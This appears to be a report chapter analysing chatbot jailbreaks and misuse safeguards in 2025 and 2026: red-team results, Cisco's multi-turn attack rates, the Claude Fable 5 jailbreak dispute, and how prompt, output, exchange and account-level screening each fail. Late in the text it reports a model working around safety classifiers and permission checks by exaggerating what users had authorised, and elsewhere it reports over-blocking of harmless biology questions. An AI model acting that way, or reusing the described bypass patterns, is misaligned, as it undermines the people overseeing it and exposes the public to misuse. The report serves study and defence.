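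Google's cascade uses two thresholds, relying on the probe alone when its score is very low or very high and running a full language model only when the score falls in between. In Anthropic's design, a high probe score always leads to a second check. When Kramár and colleagues sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty was large. One version of the cascade did better than Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost.

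These results led Google to use probes in its public Gemini products. They support Anthropic's finding that a cascade can be cheaper to run and more accurate than a language model alone. They don't show that such a system can resist a determined attacker, because the new techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapted to the defence.

OpenAI has since equipped two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, with classifiers that read the models' activations. The classifiers focus on sensitive subjects and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it.

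Anthropic extended its design from CBRN weapons to cyberattacks. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, released in June, describes a probe on all traffic, followed by a language-model classifier. The system combines the results of the two. In training, Anthropic gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent. In a test where models had to write working attacks on a browser component, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 sessions, after an average of 27 turns. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the same two stages, but Anthropic allowed that model to look for security flaws in source code so that programmers could fix them.

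Screening that used little compute could still block many harmless questions. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers that blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable Claude model. It thought Fable 5 could seriously help someone develop a biological weapon, and its classifiers could not yet separate dangerous questions from harmless ones precisely enough. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's constitution to allow more harmless uses and retrained the classifier. In August, the company reported that this had cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

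## April 2025 to December 2026: what testers obtained from commercial chatbots

Anthropic's bug bounties used a fixed list of CBRN questions and a grading scheme, so it was fairly clear what counted as a success. Most public tests of commercial chatbots had looser criteria. Security researchers and journalists asked for many kinds of forbidden content, and often treated any answer as a success if the chatbot should have refused. They obtained a lot of this content, but their results are hard to compare with those of the bounties or with each other.

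### Two jailbreaks on eight services

In April 2025, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which publicises software flaws, published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*. The note describes two methods that worked on several companies' chatbots with almost identical wording. David Kuszmar reported the first, "Inception", which used a fictional scenario and worked on ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral's chatbot. Jacob Liddle reported the second, which reframed the question. The note lists the same services for it, except Meta AI.

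The content included instructions on illegal drugs, weapons, phishing emails and malware. The centre considered the jailbreaks "of low severity on their own", but thought that a weakness shared by so many services increased the risk. The note shows that both methods worked across models, but because the centre published no success rates or numbers of attempts, readers cannot tell whether either was universal on any of them.

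According to the note, various companies sent statements and changed their services to block the jailbreaks. The only statement it includes is from DeepSeek, which called the report a "traditional jailbreak attack" and not a flaw in the system's architecture. DeepSeek also said the model had made up the confidential settings it seemed to reveal. The note's vendor list marks DeepSeek as "not affected" by the first jailbreak, but the main text includes it among the affected services. According to the list, the centre had received no statement from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or X.

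In *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, a July 2026 article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Kuszmar (2026) wrote that he had found several such weaknesses and that they affected nearly all the major language models. He called for companies to slow deployment and be more open, and for large-scale research into the models' safety. The count of seven jailbreaks comes from iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report with the byline "newsbot". It lists the content as recipes for an incendiary weapon and an illegal drug, and advice on a uranium enrichment facility. Two of the seven worked on Claude, and Anthropic marked both as resolved.

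The same report, from 5 December 2026, says that the researcher retested Inception a few days before Anthropic's stock market listing and that the same prompts still worked on Claude. He also said that Anthropic had not answered his messages and that even the most basic blacklist would have stopped the attack. The researcher is evidently Kuszmar, since he reported Inception in 2025 and the report links to his article.

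If the claim is right, Anthropic's fix either never worked fully or stopped working in a later version. One success would be enough to show this, but not how often the jailbreak works. The remark about a blacklist is fair, though a blacklist would stop only the exact wording. A company that has marked a jailbreak as resolved should at least be able to block that wording.

### Conversations about biological weapons

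*A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, a *New York Times* report by Dance, described chatbot conversations that Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had shared with the newspaper. ChatGPT had discussed ways to spread a biological agent, Gemini had compared diseases of farm animals, and Claude had produced a recipe for a new toxin. Esvelt withheld some other material because he considered it too dangerous to share. He was probably right to do so, but outsiders can't judge the most worrying examples as a result.

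OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), a 29 April entry in a database of AI incidents, apparently covers the same conversations. Its AI-generated summary describes "detailed, step-by-step instructions" that security experts hired by AI companies had documented. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, gives a more cautious account of the coverage, reporting that experts found technical errors in one long laboratory protocol and warned that chatbots alone do not suddenly make complex biological weapons easy to produce. The companies replied that many of the tests had used older models, that newer ones would refuse some of the most serious requests, and that the examples did not "meaningfully increase" what an untrained person could do.

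The conversations are a selection, so they can't show how often the chatbots gave such answers. The errors also don't establish how dangerous the answers were, because a mistake that would stop a novice might not stop a trained biologist, who could correct it and use the rest.

Hundreds of ordinary users around the world asked ChatGPT and other chatbots for similar things, including how to make diseases more dangerous, according to Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026), a Norwegian account of a *Wall Street Journal* investigation. In several cases they got detailed step-by-step instructions. Constantin (2026) reported from the same investigation, in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, that biology experts judged some of the answers "dangerously accurate".

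If a chatbot answers a forbidden question that is asked directly, its safeguards have failed without a jailbreak. Stricter safeguards had drawbacks too. Constantin reported that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

In September 2026, the BBC reported that the security company Mindgard had gotten two models from the Chinese company Moonshot, Kimi K2.6 and Kimi K3 Swarm, to explain how to make biological weapons and carry out assassinations (Vallance, 2026, *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons*). Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, said that once the jailbreak worked, the model would "talk about any topic" and even suggest other harmful ones. That is a claim of a universal jailbreak, but the BBC gave no success rate to support it. Moonshot began an internal review, said it welcomed outside input and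 was discussing the findings with Mindgard.

### Cisco's tests, and where the 88% comes from

Constantin's article was also one of several that made Cisco's research widely known. It reported that researchers at Cisco, which sells network and security products, had gotten ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to give information about biological weapons within five conversation turns. The headline gave success rates of up to 88%.

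This figure appears to come from a broader study that Cisco had published in May. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models on many kinds of harmful or unwanted content. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts. They also ran 1,456 conversations in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. These conversations averaged 4.8 attacks each, for a total of 6,986. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

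| Model | Single prompts | Attacks in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off (xAI) | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on (xAI) | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova Micro (Amazon) | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| Nova Lite (Amazon) | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Five Claude models (Anthropic) | 2.2–3.6% | 11.2–16.2% |
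| Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | 34.1% | 7.9% |

The other two models, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano, each gave way to about 12% of attacks in conversation.

The 88% is therefore Grok's rate across all kinds of content, with reasoning turned off. The study's text gives no separate rate for biological weapons, and the study had too little data to calculate a reliable one for any single model. Most content categories had only five attacks per model, and a rate based on five attacks can be 80% or 100% but not 88%.

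No model resisted every attack. Conley and Chang measured the models themselves, however, and they caution that the results do not describe finished products with content filters. The study is mainly evidence about refusal training. A company's classifiers may have stopped some of the attacks, but the published rates do not separate those cases from the model's own refusals.

The rates also depend on the choice of attacks. Cisco's team deliberately included prompts that had often succeeded before, so the rates do not measure how often an ordinary user would get harmful content. Each attack has a yes-or-no label for whether the attacker achieved the objective, and Conley and Chang reused these labels without rechecking them. They advise against treating the results as "an absolute ground-truth harm rate".

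A rate such as the 11.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 is the share of attacks that succeeded, not of conversations, and each conversation contained several attacks. If every conversation had the average number of attacks, the share of conversations with at least one success could be anywhere from about 11%, if the successes were concentrated in as few conversations as possible, to about 54%, if no conversation had more than one.

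Turning on reasoning cut Grok's rate in conversation by about half, and a developer might decide whether to use it based on speed or cost without realising that it affects safety. The differences among the Claude models are too small to mean much. Models faced an average of about 466 attacks each in conversation, so the margin of error is roughly three percentage points, and probably more because attacks within one conversation are related.

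Bondarev (2026) reports in *Cisco Research Shows Frontier AI Models Failing Under Multi-Turn Attacks* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not publicly responded to the study by the day after its release. Cisco has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since it argues that companies need protection outside the model and sells a product for this. But the chatbot makers evidently agree that such protection is needed, because they have been adding it themselves.

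### A plan to discourage voting

In October 2026, less than two weeks before the US midterm elections, the publication Transformer reported that it had gotten Claude Opus 4.6 to plan a campaign to manipulate the vote. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election*, described an 11-page plan for a covert social media operation to discourage Americans from voting, which covered staffing, sample posts and the risk of detection.

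The conversation began with an alternative history unrelated to American elections and gradually moved towards the real vote, running to nearly 50,000 words over several days. An anonymous source had shown the approach to the publication Transformer, which then got a similar result on a separate account. The result was therefore more than a fluke, but the article's description of the test gives no overall success rate.

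An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company's policy forbids using Claude for deceptive political campaigns. In April, Anthropic had published results from its own simulated influence operations, which also ran over several turns. Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately in 90% of them and Opus 4.7 in 94%. These were different models, so the figures are not directly comparable with Transformer's result, but they suggest that result should not be very surprising. If each conversation had an independent 10% or 6% chance of going wrong, a persistent person would get one inappropriate response after an average of 10 or about 17 conversations.

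It is less clear how much the document would help anyone. Such a campaign would cost millions of dollars, and people with that much money can hire someone to plan it. Claude may be more useful for writing the campaign's material. Stokel-Walker notes that Anthropic had recently disrupted a commercial influence operation that used Claude to write for about 70 fraudulent news outlets, supported by more than 250 fake commenting accounts.

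### What counts as a success

Claude clearly broke Anthropic's rules in Transformer's test, and many of the successes in these tests are also policy violations. A policy violation is the easiest kind of success to measure, because a grader only has to compare the answer with a rule. It is also the weakest evidence of danger, because a vague paragraph about how a weapon works and a complete set of instructions could both break the same rule.

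The biology conversations are better evidence of danger, because specialists read them and judged some of the content accurate. But accurate information may already be in textbooks, and a correct answer to one question may leave out the difficult part of a project. Wang and colleagues, in their bomb-making study, and Anthropic, in its bounties, tried to account for this by grading how much technical detail an answer gave.

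Even these methods grade the text, and a text can score well without helping a real person do anything. Researchers have to run trials with people to find out whether it helps, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4. Such trials are slow and expensive, and the evidence is still indirect because participants can't actually make a weapon.

Companies can also use a strict definition to play down a result. When a hacker published answers from Claude Fable 5 on sensitive subjects, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and provide meaningful assistance. By that standard, Transformer's 11 pages might not count as a jailbreak. But someone who reads in Anthropic's policy that Claude may not help with election manipulation would reasonably expect it to refuse, whether or not the plan would be useful.

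### One success, or a method for many questions

To show that a jailbreak is universal, testers would have to try a single method on a fixed set of questions in one field and report how many the chatbot answered. None of these tests did this. Transformer obtained one document on one subject. Kuszmar's methods produced several kinds of content on several chatbots, which suggests breadth but doesn't measure it. Anthropic has distinguished narrow jailbreaks from universal ones in its own defence, calling one incident involving Fable 5 "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

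A success rate averaged over many attacks also does not show whether any of them is universal. Suppose a tester tries ten methods on the same 100 questions and 10% of the 1,000 attempts succeed. One method may have worked on every question while the other nine always failed, which would make that method a universal jailbreak, or each method may have worked on only ten questions, in which case none is universal.

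In Cisco's tests, Conley and Chang grouped the attacks in conversation into five families, such as role-play and gradual escalation. Within every family, the success rates against the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79.5 percentage points, so at least 79.5% of the attacks must have succeeded against the most vulnerable model. Grok, with reasoning off, had high rates in all five. Each family contains many different attacks, so this doesn't prove that any single one was universal, but an attacker would apparently have had little trouble finding one that worked on that model.

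### Short inputs and long conversations

Conley and Chang argue that tests with single prompts understate the risk, because real attackers rephrase their requests and try again. Their results for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro support this, but for the three Nova models, success rates were 26 to 35 percentage points lower in conversations than with single prompts. The single prompts and the conversations used different attacks, so the study can't separate the effect of a longer conversation from the effect of the attacks themselves.

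*APort Vault* (2026) shows how misleading an average can be. It measured how often attackers could get AI agents to make unauthorised payments. At the three middle levels of difficulty, across the six kinds of attack it compared, 10 of 36,637 single-turn attempts succeeded, compared with 130 of 34,913 multi-turn attempts, which is nearly 14 times the rate. But 112 of the 130 multi-turn successes came from one kind of attack, in one group of similar sessions. Without that kind, the multi-turn rate was only about twice the single-turn rate, at 18 in about 32,700 compared with 9 in about 34,500. The benchmark's numbers don't carry over to harmful answers from chatbots, because it concerns payments, but Cisco's averages could hide similar clusters.

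The length of a jailbreak also affects how much of a threat it is. Anyone can copy a short one from a web page and use it within seconds, and the same text may work on several services, as both jailbreaks in the CERT Coordination Center's note did. A company that knows the text can block it just as quickly, at least until someone changes the wording. A conversation like Transformer's takes much more work to repeat, and it gives the company days to notice if it is looking for that kind of misuse.

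### Content that CBRN classifiers were not built to catch

Transformer's result is little evidence of how well Anthropic's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) classifiers work. They protected Claude Opus 4.6 by May 2026, but Anthropic leaves unrelated harms to other safeguards, so a classifier that let through a plan to discourage voting would have been working as intended.

The same is true of much of the other content that testers obtained.

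| Content | Who reported it | Is it a CBRN subject? |
|---|---|---|
| Election manipulation | Stokel-Walker | No |
| Illegal drugs | CERT Coordination Center, iGuRu.gr | No |
| Phishing and malware | CERT Coordination Center | No, though some newer models have separate classifiers for cyberattacks |
| Incendiary weapons | iGuRu.gr | Probably not |
| Uranium enrichment | iGuRu.gr | Yes |
| Biological weapons | Dance, Constantin, Vallance | Yes |

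For subjects outside CBRN, a chatbot may depend mainly on refusal training, which has been the easiest layer to defeat since 2023. A company could also build classifiers for drugs or elections, but it would be hard to define what they should block. Campaign staff, journalists and political scientists, for example, routinely discuss turnout and persuasion. Each new classifier would also add false positives.

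The last two rows of the table are more serious for the companies, but they don't establish that a classifier failed. iGuRu.gr's report does not name the chatbot that gave the advice on uranium. If Claude wrote its toxin recipe before Anthropic introduced its classifiers in May 2025, there was no classifier in place to block it. If Claude wrote it with a current classifier running, and the recipe was good enough to use, the system described in the previous two sections failed. This is why it matters that, according to the companies, many of the tests used older models, though some may not have.

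## February to December 2026: how hard universal jailbreaks have become, and what was done

Journalists and security companies have shown that commercial chatbots still give some harmful answers, but they have rarely recorded how much work it takes to get them. At the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models in partnership with their developers, experts pose as attackers, look for a universal jailbreak and record how long they needed.

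### From ten minutes to several hours

The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is its first public overview of results from two years of testing, according to the government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). It compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for questions about biological misuse on the earlier system, and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, on the later one.

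The increase is partly because the expert only had to find and apply a publicly known weakness to break the earlier system, but had to develop a new jailbreak for the later one. A company could therefore raise its time on this measure a great deal just by fixing well-known weaknesses. That would still be useful, because anyone can copy a public jailbreak, whereas the UK AI Security Institute expects a novice to take far longer than seven hours to develop a new one.

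The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. The jailbroken systems gave answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

Progress has also been uneven. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to break. On the same model, jailbreaks for subjects other than biology were often much easier to find, and some systems answered certain forbidden questions without any jailbreak. Open models are the hardest to protect, because whoever runs one can switch off its classifiers, and the developer cannot fix copies already downloaded.

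More capable models are not reliably harder to attack. The institute compared models' scores on GPQA, the difficult science test, with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition. Capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). A more capable chatbot can be easier to attack if it understands a language or encoding that a weaker classifier does not, a gap that Wei and colleagues warned about in 2023. The institute thinks resistance depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences.

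The institute argues for safeguards mainly because of the delay they provide, though seven hours may not sound like much protection. Building a model with any given ability gets cheaper over time, so other developers will eventually be able to offer the same ability with weaker protection or none. Strong safeguards on the leading models give governments and others time to prepare before that happens.

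*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes two later results. In April 2026, the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. In June, Anthropic reported that the institute had jailbroken Claude Fable 5 within hours for single-turn conversations, and had extended the jailbreak within days to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. CNAS does not call the second jailbreak universal.

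CNAS presents these results as signs of "a new era of easier jailbreak discovery", which it attributes to an automated attack that the institute developed in February. The times are weak evidence for this, because six hours is not much less than seven, the models are different, and CNAS does not show that the testers used the automated attack in either case. The figures do suggest that the 40-fold increase did not continue at anything like the same pace.

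The number of hours experts need to find a jailbreak also depends heavily on who the experts are. Participants in Anthropic's last bug bounty spent about 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. That is hard to reconcile with the institute's times unless the institute's testers are unusually skilled, have better access or faced weaker systems, and all three may be true.

### What a long search gives away

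In February 2026, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that a fully automated attack had produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and had defeated GPT-5's prompt filter. McKenzie and colleagues had earlier found in *STACK* that attackers could defeat layered classifiers.

An automated search of this kind is hard to stop by checking one exchange at a time, but it triggers a great many flags before it succeeds. Davies and colleagues therefore recommend also monitoring across batches of requests.

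Suppose an attacker triggers 1,000 flags (an invented figure) before finding a jailbreak. The classifier has worked correctly 1,000 times, but if nobody counts the flags, the attacker can keep trying until an attempt gets through. If the company suspends the account at the 20th flag, the search ends about 2% of the way through.

An ordinary user would rarely reach 20 flags. Anthropic's production system flagged 0.05% of live traffic, and at that rate a user would expect 20 flags after about 40,000 requests. Some specialists would reach 20 much sooner, so the company would need to review accounts before closing them. It would also need to recognise accounts that belong to the same group, because a large search spread across them could otherwise look like many small ones.

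OpenAI had made a similar argument in 2025 about the one jailbreak that got past every layer of GPT-5's safeguards. By the same reasoning, a criminal might need considerably longer than the institute's experts took, because the experts work with the companies' cooperation and presumably do not lose their accounts partway through.

Monitoring is much less effective once an attacker has finished searching for a jailbreak, because a finished jailbreak sets off few flags. Someone who gets a copy from its inventor never has to search at all. The company then depends on hearing about the jailbreak and retraining its classifiers.

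Examining many requests together also requires keeping records of them, which reduces users' privacy. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic requires Fable 5's users to let it retain their data for 30 days. Whatever the rule's main purpose, it gives the company a month to connect suspicious requests with one another.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. In its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company described the model as more capable than any it had made generally available, and warned that its skill in cybersecurity could cause serious damage without safeguards. When the safeguards flagged a query, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers received Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted.

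An AI hacker claimed a jailbreak almost immediately, and Anthropic denied that it was a real one, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Within days of the release, US officials also heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model and apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks. This report had far greater consequences than the hacker's claim.

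The administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak was narrow and that it had received only "verbal evidence" of it. When the company did not immediately fix the problem and take the model offline, the Commerce Department issued an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using Fable 5. Anthropic responded by cutting off all public access. As CNAS notes, the government had never used export controls to restrict an AI model.

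Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read the White House's report on the jailbreak after Anthropic gave her a copy to get her opinion. She told *The Atlantic* that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

By her account, the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused an openly security-related request about the code but complied with an ordinary programming request. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the model's output into scripts for testing whether the repairs worked.

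Moussouris concluded that this was "not a guardrail bypass", because defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day. In a post excerpted by Willison, she argued that Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing software. Willison agreed, saying that security flaws are the most important bugs for a coding model to fix.

Her account is the most detailed one available from someone who read the report, though the report reached her through one side of the dispute. It also leaves unclear which mistake the safeguards made. Fable 5 refused one request about the code and then did closely related work on the same code. Either the refusal was correct and the safeguards failed when the researchers changed their request, or the help was harmless and the refusal was a false positive. Only the first mistake would be a reason to withdraw the model from the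 public.

Fable 5 returned by 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That figure covers only one technique and does not measure how many harmless repair requests the classifier also blocked. By September, however, Anthropic was letting everyone use Fable 5's successor to search source code for security flaws. It had apparently decided that at least some of the original refusals were too strict.

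CNAS proposes judging a jailbreak by four things:

- how many kinds of request it works on
- whether it still works in long conversations and agent tasks
- how dangerous the resulting content is
- how many people could obtain or repeat it

On Moussouris's account, the Fable 5 jailbreak would score low for danger, since many of the flaws were already known and people had to do part of the work. It might score higher for how many people could repeat it, if researchers at several companies did repeat it. CNAS wants the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency to reproduce reported jailbreaks and rate them before the government decides how to respond. Nobody had done this publicly before the Commerce Department acted.

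### Why cyberattacks are harder to screen for than CBRN weapons

Very few people have a good reason to ask how to make a nerve agent, and a chemist who does can usually manage without a general-purpose chatbot. A classifier can therefore block detailed instructions with little harm to anyone. Programmers, however, constantly ask about security flaws, and an answer that helps one of them repair a program may help someone else attack it.

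For example, a programmer may need a script that tries to trigger a flaw in order to check whether a patch has fixed it. The script does nothing on a patched computer, but running the same script on an unpatched one may be the beginning of an attack. An exchange classifier screens the whole conversation, which may not show where the user intends to run the script.

This makes the usual trade-off between missed attacks and false positives much worse. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, its safeguards triggered in up to 5% of sessions. A session can contain many exchanges, so this is not directly comparable with the 0.05% of exchanges that the company's CBRN system flagged. But suppose each session had 20 exchanges with an equal and independent chance of a flag. A rate of 5% per session would then mean about 0.26% per exchange, still five times as high. (Fable 5's very broad biology safeguards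 also contributed to the total.)

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, which it released in September 2026, describes safeguards meant to separate some attackers from defenders. They let users look for flaws in source code, which programmers write, but not in compiled binaries, the programs that computers run. People who maintain a program normally have its source code, while an attacker often has only the binary. Anthropic accepts that this blocks some people with innocent reasons for examining a binary.

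The rule is useful but imprecise, because much important software is open source and attackers can read that code as easily as its maintainers can. The rule also covers only the search for flaws. Anthropic still blocks other work, including developing attacks, where it thinks the skills involved help attackers more than defenders.

The company's other solution is to let organisations doing legitimate work in cybersecurity or biomedical research apply for Mythos, which has fewer restrictions. Vetting can consider an organisation's identity and purpose, which the text of a conversation cannot reliably establish. It is less useful to independent programmers who need an answer the same day.

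### A jailbreak that its inventor withheld

In July 2026, Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous hacker known for publishing jailbreaks, announced one that supposedly worked on all the major models, but withheld the method. This kept it from people who might misuse it, but also meant that others could not test the claim.

If the claim is correct, the jailbreak works across models, but it may still not be universal in the usual sense. A new universal jailbreak is quite plausible, since the institute has found them in every system it tested. But those were jailbreaks for individual systems, and a single method that works on all of them would be a greater achievement.

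### How Anthropic protects its newest models

Fable 5.1 uses the same two stages as Fable 5, a linear probe followed by a language-model classifier. The probe escalates anything it identifies as related to cybersecurity.

Here the probe works more like OpenAI's topic classifier than like the original CBRN probe, because it identifies a subject and leaves most of the judgement about harm to the second stage. This suits cybersecurity, where harmful and harmless conversations can look very similar, but it also means that the second classifier, which uses more compute, has to process a lot of ordinary security work.

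To train the classifiers, Anthropic collected harmful exchanges and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. It then repeatedly added new attacks from its own automated red-teaming. Developers can therefore use automation to find weaknesses before attackers do, without triggering account monitoring.

On most of Anthropic's services, a blocked request goes to Claude Opus 4.8. The user still gets some help, so wrongly blocking a request does less harm than refusing it outright would. In Anthropic's tests of cyber capability, the classifiers intervened so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8.

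Someone who got past Fable 5.1's classifiers would gain much more. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1, which is the same model, with its safeguards off. It gave the model 50 groups of crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser and asked it to turn them into working attacks on one component. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Claude Opus 5. The test left out some of Firefox's protections, and Mozilla had already fixed the flaws in the next version, so the result overstates the danger to people using an up-to-date browser.

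In another test, Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged essentially all of the harmful cyber examples. They blocked much less defensive programming than Fable 5's classifiers had, but more than Opus 5's. Anthropic kept a wider safety margin than for Opus 5 because Fable 5.1 is more capable. As in Anthropic's earlier automated tests, the examples were fixed, whereas an attacker would adapt to the classifiers.

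Anthropic found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, and considers the model's safeguards extremely difficult, but not impossible, to defeat. Anthropic's severity scale does not depend on breadth alone, so a universal jailbreak could still be rated below critical.

The model's own refusals did not improve as much. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, though the instructions Anthropic adds on Claude.ai reduced this problem. It was also more willing than Opus 5 to accept users' claims of authorisation that it could not check. A company cannot assume that each new model will be better at refusing than the last, which makes the classifiers more important.

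Safeguards may even have to stop the model itself from bypassing them to complete a task. While monitoring its internal use, Anthropic found cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by exaggerating what the user had authorised. These and similar cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored responses, and the company found no sign that the model was pursuing a goal of its own.

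Anthropic kept the same division when it released the next version on 9 November. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), both names again refer to one underlying model. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos 5.2.

### The pause on new releases

Three weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier (most capable) models. He wrote that its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models required, as quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. The pause has already delayed some launches and will last until Anthropic has improved the classifiers.

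Anthropic's announcement included a six-week delay to give its researchers time to develop new protections. Amodei said the company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Eadicicco (2026) writes in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the release pause is meant to ensure that safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development.

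In June, Anthropic had released Fable 5 even though its classifiers were imprecise, and had set them to block more to compensate. Lowering the blocking threshold stops more of the attacks that score just below the old one, but does little against a jailbreak that makes a harmful exchange score as harmless. Each reduction also interrupts more legitimate work. If a model is dangerous enough, the remaining options are to restrict it to vetted users or delay its release.

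The pause costs Anthropic revenue, so it is fairly good evidence that the company considers its classifiers inadequate for its next models. It is weaker evidence of how inadequate they are. In the passage Johnson quotes, Amodei gives no test results and no date for resuming releases. The essay is also partly meant to persuade competitors and legislators, since Amodei hopes other companies will copy Anthropic's practices and proposes laws to govern the pace of AI development.

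Some outsiders may be able to judge for themselves, because Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture what it calls "employee-like access" to its models.

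## What prompt filters and response screening each catch and miss

Anthropic paused its releases because it judged its misuse classifiers too weak for its next models. But a safeguard can be strong against one kind of misuse and useless against another, because each safeguard screens a different part of the conversation.

The table combines test results from several systems with reasoning about what each safeguard can read, so its entries describe tendencies rather than measured rates.

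| Case | Prompt filter | Output classifier | Exchange classifier | Account-level monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful request | Should catch it before any answer exists | Can catch the answer if the model complies | Should catch it | Catches people who keep asking |
| Harmless-looking prompt, harmful result | Often misses it | Can catch it | Can catch it | Helps only if the user repeats it |
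| Disguised response | Catches it only if the set-up looks suspicious | Misses it if the meaning depends on the prompt | Has the best chance | May notice the search for a working disguise |
| Harmful project split into innocent questions | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it if the questions are in separate conversations | Has the best chance |
| False claim of permission | Cannot check the claim | Does not read the claim | Reads the claim but cannot check it | Can compare it with the account's history |
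| Open-weight model run privately | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

### An openly harmful request

Refusal training usually makes a chatbot refuse plain requests for forbidden help. When Dhahbi and Thimmaraju sent such requests to three leading models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 each complied fully with 2% of them and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 11%. A prompt filter is a backup for those cases, which should be the easiest for it to catch.

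Many of the filters on sale in early 2025 could not do it. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, describes BELLS, a benchmark for comparing specialised guard products with general-purpose language models. The researchers wrote 990 plain prompts covering 11 kinds of harm, a third of them harmless, a third borderline and a third harmful. They then used three families of techniques to make more than 5,000 jailbreak versions. The general models, which included GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Grok 2, got only a one-line instruction to classify each prompt as harmful or benign.

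The general models did better than the specialised products. Two of the products, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, caught none of the plain harmful questions in some categories, including CBRN weapons and hacking. Some products also flagged every question inside a familiar jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe, because they had learned to recognise the template rather than harmful content. LLM Guard did well against some sophisticated jailbreaks but caught none that used a simple encoding.

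The ranking depends on how the researchers combined three results:

score = 0.25 × J + 0.25 × D + 0.5 × (1 − F)

J is the share of harmful jailbreak prompts that the filter catches, D is the share of plain harmful prompts it catches, and F is its false-positive rate on plain harmless prompts. A filter that flags everything or nothing scores 0.5. The formula leaves out harmless questions in jailbreak templates, so the hot chocolate mistake does not lower a product's score.

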